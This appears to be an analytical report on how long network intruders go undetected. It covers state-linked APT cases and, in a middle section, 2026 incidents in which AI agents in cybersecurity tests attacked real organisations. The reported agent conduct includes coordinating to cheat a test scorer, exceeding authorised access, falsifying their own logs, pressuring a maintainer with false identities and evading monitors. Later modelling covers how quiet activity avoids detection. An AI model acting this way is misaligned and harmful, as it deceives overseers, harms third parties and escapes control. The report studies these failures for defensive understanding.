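Several of these groups also used unwatched equipment outside their victims' networks to disguise where their connections came from. UNC3524 worked mostly through hijacked conference-room cameras. The BRICKSTORM group seems to have had access to a network of hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon hid its most sensitive intrusions behind a constantly changing set of relays (Zorz, 2026, *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*). So an intrusion that involves only a few of the victim's machines can depend on many others elsewhere, and somebody might notice it at any of them. Researchers at the network company Lumen eventually noticed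 Volt Typhoon's relays.

### Real credentials

Most of these intruders logged in with real accounts. According to the joint advisory, valid accounts and careful security helped Volt Typhoon stay undiscovered for so long. The BRICKSTORM group used administrators' passwords, which it had probably captured on the appliances it controlled. UNC3524 obtained privileged access to its victims' mail systems and then requested messages through the same interface legitimate programs use.

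Velvet Ant altered the software that checks passwords, so administrators who logged in to the affected machines gave the intruders their passwords. iThome's *中國駭客組織Velvet Ant滲透關鍵基礎設施，潛伏隔離網路環境近十年* (2026) reports that Sygnia found nine versions of the altered component on several machines. The intruders had built them in separate development environments, which Sygnia takes as a sign of a well-resourced and highly organised operation.

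Real credentials can't fully explain long dwell times, because they are just as common in short intrusions. Compromised credentials were the cause of 42% of the recent Sophos cases, which had a median dwell time of three days. A stolen password gets an intruder past the login without raising an alarm, but how long the intruder stays undetected probably depends more on what they do next.

### Little activity

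The Bulgarian attackers downloaded more than 130 GB of documents, or 62 million pages, covering virtually every area of government work. That averages about 71 MB a day over five years, which is less data than a few minutes of high-definition video. The downloads may have come in bursts, and nobody has published a daily record. But at a steady rate, an intruder can take this much text without ever producing much traffic.

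UNC3524 also limited its activity. Each time it visited a mailbox, it collected only the messages that had arrived since its last visit. It put very few programs on victims' computers and instead ran its tools on its own machines, through a connection into the victim's network. In the Russian case, one of the intruders' components opened a connection for only one hour a week, on Saturday night. If that had been the only sign of the intrusion, someone checking live connections at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 168 chance of seeing it.

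Yoder and colleagues similarly report that the BRICKSTORM group moved through networks and stole data in ways that produced little or no security data. This was partly due to the tools victims had, as well as the intruder's methods. The group did leave traces in places few victims checked, such as the management records of the systems that run virtual machines, and investigators later used them to reconstruct what it had done.

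An intruder who can stay longer can also work more slowly. A ransomware group that must finish within a week has to search the network, copy files and encrypt them in quick succession, while a spy with no deadline can spread the same amount of copying over a year. Low activity helps intruders go unnoticed, but it may also result partly from their expecting to stay.

### No need for money

None of the seven intruders is known to have demanded payment, which would have revealed the intrusion. Volt Typhoon had especially little reason to reveal itself. US agencies believe it wanted to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis, and such access is useful only while it remains secret.

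The Cyber Partisans' attacks allow a rough comparison between destructive and quiet intrusions by the same group. Its other attacks have often been destructive, which immediately reveals the intrusion. In the healthcare network, it took medical data but destroyed nothing, and it stayed for nearly two years. Solar hypothesises that the access was too valuable to waste, because the organisation had trusted connections to many other medical institutions. The group may also have been planning a later attack. In either case, avoiding damage probably helped it stay undetected more than any new capability did. Solar found that the features of the group's back door had barely changed over four versions, although the group had kept working on hiding it.

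However, the link between espionage and long stays is partly circular. UNC3524 targeted people who worked on mergers and other large deals, which could have suggested criminals trading on inside information. Bienstock and colleagues judged that it was a spy group partly because it had stayed hidden much longer than the median of 21 days. They were probably right, since Mandiant later attributed the intrusions to APT29, which the US government identifies with Russia's foreign intelligence service. But if investigators regularly use a long dwell time as evidence of espionage, espionage cases will look longer partly because intruders who steal the same emails and leave quickly may be classified as something else.

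These intruders may still have needed to spread. The Bulgarian attackers moved between government systems, and Velvet Ant had to cross an entire office network to reach its target. Yoder and colleagues typically found one back door in active use at each victim and at least two more appliances in reserve. The intruders spread as far as they needed to and then stopped, unlike a ransomware group, which gains by encrypting as many machines as it can.

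### How they came to light

According to Mandiant, several customers found the BRICKSTORM back door by scanning their stored backups for its code. Scanning live appliances is slow, but some backup systems can scan everything they hold. Searching for known internet addresses would have been much less effective, because Mandiant had not seen the group use the same address at two victims.

The Bulgarian government found the unauthorised access while it was introducing a new national cybersecurity system, according to Mediapool's *Държавата откри, че административни мрежи са хаквани с години*. The ministry believes the activity would otherwise most probably have remained hidden indefinitely. It has an interest in crediting its own system, but the timing supports its claim, since the access had gone undetected for about five years until the system was being installed.

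This also shows a weakness in treating the chance of detection as constant. If the existing tools can't detect an intruder, the chance may be close to zero for years and then rise sharply in the week that someone installs a better tool. An intruder that has stayed hidden from old defences for five years could still be found within a month.

FireEye discovered the SolarWinds campaign through its own security checks. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later said that staff had noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account and had called the employee, who knew nothing about it. Their investigation led to the altered SolarWinds program. FireEye's public warning was an outside tip for most of the other victims, and it exposed the whole campaign within days.

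US agencies learned of Volt Typhoon's long stays while responding to breaches, according to The Washington Times (2024). This explains how they found the old traces, but not how each victim first suspected an intruder. The first clue is also unclear for UNC3524, Velvet Ant and the Russian case, where a security firm made the discovery.

A search or new monitoring exposed the Bulgarian intrusion and some of the BRICKSTORM intrusions, and an outside tip exposed most of the SolarWinds intrusions. There is too little information to classify the other four cases. No case clearly ended by pure chance, although luck played a part in two. FireEye's staff might not have asked about the second phone, and the Bulgarian engineers were installing a system, not looking for a particular intruder. No intruder in the seven cases is known to have revealed themselves by contacting the victim.

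### After the discovery

Dwell time is counted only until discovery, but some intruders kept or regained access afterward. Whenever a victim removed UNC3524, the group broke in again by another route and immediately resumed stealing data. It also read the email of IT security staff, probably to learn whether anyone had noticed it. At one BRICKSTORM victim, the intruder installed another copy of the back door after the investigation had begun, with a timer that would have kept it silent for months.

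Velvet Ant was hard to remove because the group controlled the software that checks passwords, so changing the passwords achieved almost nothing. Sygnia warned that a careless repair could lock out the victim's administrators and interrupt critical services.

The Bulgarian government announced in November that it had cut the attackers off, more than three months after the intrusion was detected. A joint group of ministries, intelligence agencies and companies first established how far the attackers had got, then isolated the affected systems and cut their connection to the attackers' servers, and finally closed every unauthorised route it had found. It plans to monitor the infrastructure more closely for 90 days in case the attackers return. UNC3524's record suggests this is sensible, though a program with a timer of several months could outlast the monitoring.

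### How much a very long case proves

If every spy had the same constant chance of being detected each day, set to match the 122-day median for espionage, a spy would have an 11% chance of lasting 393 days, a 1 in 32,000 chance of lasting five years and about a 1 in a billion chance of lasting ten. Velvet Ant's stay would be practically impossible, so some intruders must face a much lower daily chance of detection, at least for long periods.

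Velvet Ant's ten-year intrusion is famous because it is so long, and the longest of many intrusions will be far longer than the typical one. The case therefore doesn't show that the group's typical intrusion lasts ten years. Suppose a number of similar intrusions all began at least ten years ago and faced the same constant rate of detection. The table gives the median dwell time at which the longest of them would have an even chance of reaching ten years.

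| Number of similar intrusions | Median dwell time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years |
| 100 | 509 days |
| 1,000 | 348 days |
| 10,000 | 264 days |

The best estimate of the median dwell time is ten years if there was only one such intrusion, but if there were 1,000, a median of less than a year would be enough to produce a ten-year case. Nobody knows how many there were, because failed attempts by the same groups rarely become public and successful ones may still be hidden. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, only one in 412 had lasted five years or more, but this figure excludes intrusions that nobody found.

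The seven cases are also a narrow sample. Three involve groups linked to China. The US government blames a Russian service for SolarWinds, and Mandiant later linked UNC3524 to the same service. These are mostly well-funded teams that build tools for particular victims and respond when defenders act. The Cyber Partisans are the clearest evidence that an intruder without a large state behind it can last almost two years, but they are only one case.

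The same selection makes it hard to tell which of the shared features lengthen a stay. Unmonitored appliances appear in several of the long cases, but criminals who are caught within days also break in through firewalls and remote-access devices. A fair test would compare intrusions by the same group on monitored and unmonitored equipment, including those that ended quickly. Mandiant could partly answer this for BRICKSTORM by publishing each victim's dwell time, the kind of machine the intruder used, and what led to the intruder's discovery.

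## How long AI agents went unnoticed in real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In July, about 700 agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked a company, which noticed them within days. Single agents run by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, broke into several other organisations, and nobody noticed for months.

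The victim could have noticed these intrusions, as it could with a human intruder. So could the operator, the organisation that ran the agent and kept a record of what it did, though those records were of little use until somebody read them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which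 independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they began running their own commands there, eventually on 41 of the production units that process datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If that means Monday to Wednesday, the dwell time was about two to four days. Sophos's latest median for clients it monitors continuously is two days, so this was ordinary for a well-monitored company.

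Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack. Its monitoring, which uses an AI model to sort security signals, flagged a combination of them. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread over a weekend, so an early signal may have gone unread until Monday, although Hugging Face doesn't say so.

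Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines, but these steps may not be what ended most of the attack. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents' activity had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July. The case therefore shows how quickly a victim can notice a large attack better than it shows how long the agents could have kept their access.

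Hugging Face detected the attack without learning who was responsible. On 16 July it still did not know which AI model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### What OpenAI saw and what it understood

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack on 20 July, nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face. The investigation had started with an alert on 19 July about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It might therefore have soon traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

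People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Since mid-May, agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages.

| Date | Days since first message | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent posts a request for a missing file | None known |
| About 26 May | 14 | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | One team sees both |
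| 27 June | 46 | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders find the message board but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | 53–54 | The package server fails | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control, and rebuild the server |
| 19 July | 68 | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders stop the tests |
| 20 July | 69 | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies link their investigations |

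The start date is debatable. An agent wrote a file to the server on 20 April, the first known case of its kind, but OpenAI doesn't describe that file as a message. Counting from that date would add 22 days to each figure.

The dwell time depends more on the end date. It was 14 days if the team that saw the message board in May reported it to anyone else, and 46 days if it didn't. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team reported it. The company took 69 days to understand that its agents were working together and had attacked someone outside the company.

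The failure on 27 June differed from the one at the US federal agency where nobody read the first alert. Responders read the alert, traced the scanning to the right test and found the message board, but the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. They may have seen little cause for alarm because the test required agents to hack, which gave the scanning an innocent explanation that it would not have had on an accountant's computer.

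OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had found the board more than a week earlier.

OpenAI's response in July dealt mainly with the software. It blocked the vulnerable routes through the server, withdrew a password the agents shared, told the server software's developer about the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

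Agents gained administrator control of the package server on 26 June, and responders discovered this nine days later, on 5 July. That dwell time equals Mandiant's 2025 median for intrusions that victims found themselves. But the responders found the takeover only because the agents had used the server so heavily that it stopped working. If the agents had used it less, the takeover could have lasted longer.

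Even after a correct alert, an intruder can keep working until someone responds. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the reasoning that agents write down as they work. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what the signs looked like, so the monitoring might do worse on an unfamiliar case.

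The shutdown was also incomplete at first. Staff had reported by 23 July that everything using the family of experimental models was off, but they later found another version of the model, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this version had misbehaved or hidden itself. The company still took about six more days to find it, although it was looking for copies of the model on its own computers.

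### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 stored test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July the company had identified three incidents involving six runs. The instructions in each test told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the access open.

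The earliest of these runs date from April and had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. The figure is a range because Anthropic doesn't date each incident separately. Anthropic began notifying the victims on 27 July, and the two it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing.

The incidents involved few agents but were not always quiet. In one, four runs of the same test attacked the same company and reached several hundred rows of data in its live systems. In another, a single agent scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company. Each target's owner may have seen only a few connections, which is common for anything attached to the internet.

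In the third incident, the agent published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had run it, including a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. The agent used credentials stolen from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. Although PyPI detected the package quickly, Anthropic learned of the incident only through its July search.

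The package was easy to catch because it was in a public place that automatic systems scan for malware. Removing it did not undo what had already happened on the 15 systems. As at OpenAI, a defender responded correctly to a sign of the intrusion without discovering the intrusion itself.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, adds a fourth incident. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out an intrusion in January. The intrusion had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

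Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, the stored records of what its models wrote and did. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity. The records therefore seem unlikely to contain many more, unless both stages tend to miss the same kind of incident.

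Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to classify its actions as causing no real harm. The large search found the incident, but Anthropic already knew about it when it designed the search.

Each agent run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, and the months of delay came afterwards, when only traces were left to find. Mandiant's overall median implies a detection rate of 5% per day, which would give a victim a 2% to 7% chance of noticing an intruder in that time. Most human intruders who stayed so briefly would probably escape notice too. The January case therefore shows that traces of an AI intrusion can go unread for half a year, but not that an agent can keep working in someone else's network for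 that long.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation of all four incidents by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR also did an initial scan of its own tests and reported on 31 August that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

### AISI and Meta

A test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was also small, but staff discovered the problem much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Most were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project.

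The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, on the morning of 28 July, so the behaviour had gone unnoticed for about three days at most. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

An agent working largely alone does not always stay hidden for months. AISI had people watching its network traffic, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had not realised that their tests were connected to the internet. AISI's monitoring was designed for general security, not for these tests. It detected the agent because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and Tor traffic stands out on a research network.

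This agent also created false identities to put pressure on a maintainer of the project, and when someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it, but AISI discovered the agent from its own alert.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the announcement to Thursday 6 August, while CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* dates it to Wednesday. Irregular had run this test too, and its spokesperson said the cause was the test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Meta promised a report after completing its investigation. Its announcement gave no date for the intrusion or its discovery, so the dwell time is unknown.

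### Intrusions directed by people

Criminals also used AI agents in 2026, but the best-documented cases show more about speed than about dwell time. TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses logs, dated 19 March to 21 April, from a Russian-speaking criminal who used an AI agent to control eight computers at a dental clinic. The criminal already controlled the computers on 23 March, when the agent moved them to a new control server. If the criminal kept control until the logs end, it lasted at least 29 days. TrendAI Research does not say when the break-in happened or when the clinic discovered it.

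Each infected computer was set to contact the control server every five seconds. A machine left on all day would have made contact 17,280 times, about as many events as Hugging Face recorded in the whole attack on its systems. These contacts resembled ordinary web traffic, so the number of events is a poor measure of how noticeable an intrusion is.

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked the operation to an AI hacking tool but could not tell how the work was divided between the tool and the person using it.

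### How the cases compare

| Case | Scale | Time until the victim noticed | Time until the operator noticed | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | About 700 agents, over 17,000 recorded events | About 2 to 4 days | 9 days | The victim's monitoring; at OpenAI, an alert about other activity |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, June | Several agents | OpenAI was also the victim | 9 days | A server failure |
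| Anthropic, three incidents, from April | Six runs, one agent in each | The two victims reached by 30 July had not noticed | Up to 12 to 16 weeks | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, January | One run, one agent | Unknown | 6 to 8 months | Gathering records for METR |
| AISI, July | Ten runs, 19 actions | One maintainer refused the code; date not given | At most about 3 days | Network monitoring |
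| Meta, disclosed in August | One model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dental clinic, March to April | Eight computers, one criminal using AI | Unknown | A criminal ran the agent | Logs obtained by researchers |

In this table, the victim of the largest attack noticed it within days, and the longest delays involved single agents. But the victims also differed. Hugging Face is a technology company with AI-assisted monitoring, whereas the organisations in Anthropic's first three incidents had weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login. Those organisations may have been worse at noticing intruders of any size, so a detection rate per action calculated from the Hugging Face case might not apply to them.

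Anthropic's evidence that victims noticed nothing also comes from only two organisations. If victims noticed half of all such intrusions, both organisations would still miss theirs one time in four.

The delays at Anthropic depend heavily on when the company decided to search its records. If OpenAI had understood and disclosed its agents' behaviour in late May, Anthropic might have searched two months earlier, and the April runs would have gone unnoticed for one or two months instead of about three. The agents and their victims would have been the same. Without any such disclosure, the incidents might still be unknown. Other developers may have similar incidents in records they have never searched.

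Most of these agents also did not try to hide from their victims. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its incidents, and its models had been told that they were in a simulation. OpenAI's agents did tamper with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained a falsified entry. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. But Hugging Face's account mentions "decoy activity", so some of the agents' actions may have misled the victim, intentionally or not.

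An agent that tried to stay hidden might last longer, but disguise can backfire, as it did in the AISI case, where the agent's use of Tor gave it away. The operators also had the advantage of being able to read what their agents had done, and the January intrusion came to light only because Anthropic had kept the transcript. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had this advantage, but it would be missing if an AI system ran on machines without the machine owners' knowledge.

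## Whether smaller and quieter intrusions last longer

Quiet intruders probably stay hidden longer than noisy ones, up to a limit. The evidence that small intrusions outlast large ones is much weaker. An intrusion can be small because it involves few machines, little activity per day or few victims. These often go together, but not always, and each affects the chance of detection differently. The SolarWinds intrusion, for example, reached 18,000 customers but involved little activity at most of them.

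### Activity per day

Suppose the detection rate has two parts. The background rate, *b*, covers discoveries that don't depend on what the intruder does that day, such as those from an audit, a new scanning tool or an outside warning. The other part is the number of observable actions per day, *a*, multiplied by the chance that defenders notice any one of them, *p*. The detection rate is then

*r* = *b* + *ap*

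and the median is again 0.693 divided by *r*.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) makes a similar distinction for tools of attack, such as a secret software flaw. It defines a tool's "stealth" as the chance that it still works next year if the attacker uses it now, and its "persistence" as the chance that it still works if the attacker holds it back. Persistence corresponds to the background rate alone, and stealth to the background rate plus *ap*. One example in the paper assumes that using a tool halves its chance of still working a year later, which would make *ap* about 0.19% per day. A blog post from the University of Kent objected that users of the model have to guess the probabilities. The same objection applies here, because nobody has measured *p* for a real network.

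The attack on Hugging Face gives one rough estimate of *p*, the chance that a single action leads to discovery. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents. If an intruder typically has an even chance of being discovered within that many actions, *p* is about 1 in 25,400. With no background rate of discovery, an intruder who took ten actions a day would then have a median dwell time of almost five years (1,760 days).

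| Actions per day | Median with no background rate | With a background rate of 0.1% per day | With a background rate of 0.57% per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 years | 667 days | 121 days |
| 10 | 4.8 years | 497 days | 114 days |
| 100 | 176 days | 140 days | 72 days |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 17 days | 15 days |

The background rate of detection limits how much time an intruder gains by doing less. At 0.57% per day, the median dwell time is 122 days even for an intruder who does nothing. At that rate, going from ten actions a day to one adds only a week.

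The background rate is unlikely to be zero. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how attackers communicate with their malware, points out that defenders can catch a break-in only if the right tool is working when it happens. They can find an established intruder at any later time, and their tools may have improved by then.

Slowing down also doesn't help an intruder get more done in this model. With a background rate of 0.1%, an intruder who takes ten actions a day completes about 5,000 by the median discovery date, 16 months in. An intruder who takes 1,000 actions a day completes about 17,200 by the median discovery date, 17 days in.

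### Why the five-year figure is weak

Even if the model were right, one discovery gives only a very rough estimate of *p*. At ten actions a day, the 95% confidence interval for the median time to discovery runs from 11 months to 132 years. Treating 17,600 as the average number of actions before discovery, instead of the median, lowers the central estimate from 4.8 years to 3.3.

The count of actions is also doubtful. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), about 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. Without those, the median is 3.5 years. The timeline groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters, and if defenders notice clusters instead of single commands, the median at ten clusters a day would be 1.7 years. Hugging Face recovered the actions largely from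 the agents' own logs, which were on an outside machine the agents had taken over, so it could not have observed all of them at the time.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack's 17,600 actions, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. The chance that an action leaves a signal must therefore be much higher than 1 in 25,400.

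The simple model also leaves out that Hugging Face detected the attack from a combination of signals. If detection requires two signals on the same day and signals are rare, a tenfold cut in activity lowers the daily chance of detection about a hundredfold, because each signal becomes ten times less likely. A slow intruder would then do better than the table shows, and could get more done in total than a fast one. A security team that stores signals for months and combines them would remove much of this advantage.

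The model also treats all actions as equally visible, which they clearly aren't. On OpenAI's research systems, a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones, triggered the alert of 27 June. But none of the more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged there in July seems to have triggered an alert. If each had had more than about a 1 in 23,000 chance of triggering one, at least one alert would have been very likely.

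A few loud actions can therefore matter more than many quiet ones. In an invented case, an intruder takes ten quiet actions a day, each with a 1 in 23,000 chance of detection, and stays undetected for a median of 4.4 years. If it also runs one port sweep a month, with a 1 in 10 chance of detection, the median drops to six months. The sweeps are about one in 300 of the actions but account for nearly 90% of the detection rate.

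How visible an intrusion is also depends on how well it is disguised. The agents at Hugging Face sent their commands and results through public services with good reputations and encrypted much of the traffic. When investigators later scanned the logs for stolen secrets, a simple search found only a quarter of those they eventually recovered. The rest were in the logs too, but were unreadable until the investigators reproduced the agents' encryption key.

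The Hugging Face figure, a 1 in 25,400 chance of being noticed per contact, can be badly wrong for other networks. At the dental clinic, a criminal used an AI agent to control eight computers. If those computers ran all day, they contacted the criminal's server about 138,000 times a day, and at the Hugging Face rate the clinic would have had an even chance of noticing within about three hours. The criminal seems to have kept control for at least 29 days. The contacts looked ordinary, and a dental clinic presumably watches its network less closely than Hugging Face does.

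*Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical study of layered defences, considers a constant detection rate reasonable when there is no reason to think the attacker becomes more or less detectable over time. A constant rate describes the Hugging Face attack poorly because the agents' activity ranged from about 1,100 actions on the quietest days to 7,700 on 11 July.

### Models of slow attackers

Most research on whether slow attackers last longer consists of models that assume a link between activity and detection. *PowerAlert* (2017) describes a tool that checks a computer's integrity by measuring its power use, and models the tool and an attacker as players in a game. In this game, the attacker is less likely to be detected if it spends more time inactive. If the tool checks rarely, though, the attacker can be active much of the time and still avoid detection. How much an intruder gains from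 being quiet therefore depends on how often the defender checks.

Altshuler, Aharony and colleagues (2010), in *Stealing Reality*, modelled malware that spreads between phones to collect data on who knows whom. At each step, an infected phone has a set chance of infecting a neighbour. A higher chance speeds up collection but makes detection more likely, and detection ends the collection. They ran the model on data from real phone networks, including one with 7,706 phones and 17,404 links.

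In one of the paper's examples, the malware collected the most information when its chance of spreading was 4% per step, with a second, lower peak at about 50%. Very slow spreading was also best in many of the other scenarios, but not all. In the simple per-action model, by contrast, a slower intruder never gets more done. The results probably differ partly because the malware needs time on each phone to learn the owner's contacts, so if it spreads too fast, defenders may stop it before it has learned much.

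This helps explain why an intruder might choose to be slow, but it is not evidence that slow intruders last longer. Altshuler and colleagues assumed that faster spreading raises the risk of detection, and measured how much information was collected, not how long the intruder stayed hidden.

### Number of machines

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) has the best available data on how many computers an attack targeted and how long it stayed hidden. For each of the 18 zero-day attacks found in Symantec's old download records, it gives the first known use, the date the flaw became public and the number of computers targeted before then. The figures below group the attacks by number of computers.

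| Computers targeted | Attacks | Median time before disclosure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 182 days | 19 to 498 days |
| 12 to 102 | 7 | 484 days | 171 to 819 days |
| 20,000 or more | 3 | 319 days | 261 to 885 days |

The attacks that hit the fewest computers had the shortest median duration, the opposite of what we would expect if smaller intrusions lasted longer. The shortest attack hit one computer and the longest hit 1.5 million. Ranking all 18 attacks by duration and by number of computers hit gives a correlation of about +0.56, where +1 would mean identical rankings.

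This does not show that spreading helps an attack stay hidden, because attacks that last longer have more time to reach new computers. An attack that hits one new computer a month reaches one in its first month and 20 in 20 months, even if the number of computers has no effect on discovery. The period also ends at public disclosure, not detection. The 1.5 million computers were targeted by several kinds of malware that used the same flaw, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The data don't support the claim that small attacks last longer, but they can't rule it out.

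How long an intrusion goes undetected seems to depend more on visible damage than on the number of machines infected. Axelrod and Iliev describe an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco that reached 30,000 workstations and aimed to destroy data. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. The Conficker worm, which copies itself between computers, infected about 370,000 machines and went undetected for more than two months. Stuxnet did physical damage but escaped detection for 17 months. It ran centrifuges too fast only in short bursts and hid the change from the control panel.

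A very small footprint also doesn't guarantee a long stay. In the individual business accounts that Shah and colleagues studied, about half of the attackers were active for less than a day. Many may have finished and left before anyone could notice, so these short periods don't necessarily reflect quick detection.

Which machines an intruder uses probably matters more than how many. Ten appliances without security software may add less risk of detection than one monitored laptop. Mandiant reports that some spies capture network traffic on edge devices and read passwords and other sensitive data from it. These spies don't have to move to servers or workstations, so their choice of device explains the small number of machines, the low activity and the lack of monitoring. An additional machine may also show almost no activity, like the reserve appliances that the BRICKSTORM group kept in its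 victims' networks.

### Number of victims

An intruder who breaks into 50 organisations on the same day should be discovered much sooner than one who breaks into a single organisation. If each organisation would take a median of 122 days to notice, and they detect independently, their detection rates add up and the median time to the first discovery is 122 divided by 50, or about 2.4 days.

The first discovery matters most if it exposes the other intrusions. If only one in ten victims that find the intruder recognises a wider campaign and warns the rest, the median time to the first warning is about 26 days. That is still well below 122 days, so an intruder with many victims should usually lose access to them all quite early.

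BRICKSTORM doesn't fit this prediction, since intrusions at several victims lasted 393 days on average. This is probably because the victims all had appliances without EDR, so their chances of detecting the intruders were not independent. One victim may also have found the intrusion early and told nobody.

If all the victims share a blind spot that lowers each one's detection rate to 0.01% per day, the median time until the first of 50 victims notices rises from 2.4 days to 139. A single victim would take a median of 19 years at that rate, so the number of victims still matters. But a campaign that relies on a shared blind spot can also end suddenly, because one new scanning method may expose the intruder at many victims at once.

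SolarWinds is an even clearer example of victims' discoveries not being independent. The intruders entered about 110 organisations. If each had discovered them independently, with the median dwell time for espionage, the first discovery should have come after about a day. It took up to nine months. For the first independent discovery to have a median of nine months, each victim's own median would have to be about 80 years. All the victims trusted the same supplier's update, and the other 99% of recipients, which the intruders never entered, presumably had little activity to notice.

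Still, an intruder with more victims is more likely to hit an unusually watchful one. If 1% of organisations could spot a given intruder within days, an intruder with 50 victims would have a 39% chance of hitting at least one of them. With 110 victims, the chance would be 67%. In the SolarWinds case, the victim that noticed the intrusion was a security company.

### What else differs between large and small intrusions

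The intruder's aim is probably the most important confounder, meaning another difference that could explain why small intrusions seem to last longer. Even a quiet extortionist eventually contacts the victim, which reveals the intrusion. Axelrod and Iliev's model also suggests that aim affects how active an attacker is. Criminals who steal card details gain about the same amount whenever they act, so they do best to use a tool as soon and for as long as possible. A state may do better to wait for a crisis. The median dwell times for ransomware (nine days) and espionage (122 days) therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from how noisy the intruders are.

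Skill is another confounder, because a skilled intruder may do less and also hide their activity better. The type of equipment matters too, since an intruder on an unmonitored router can be fairly active without anyone noticing.

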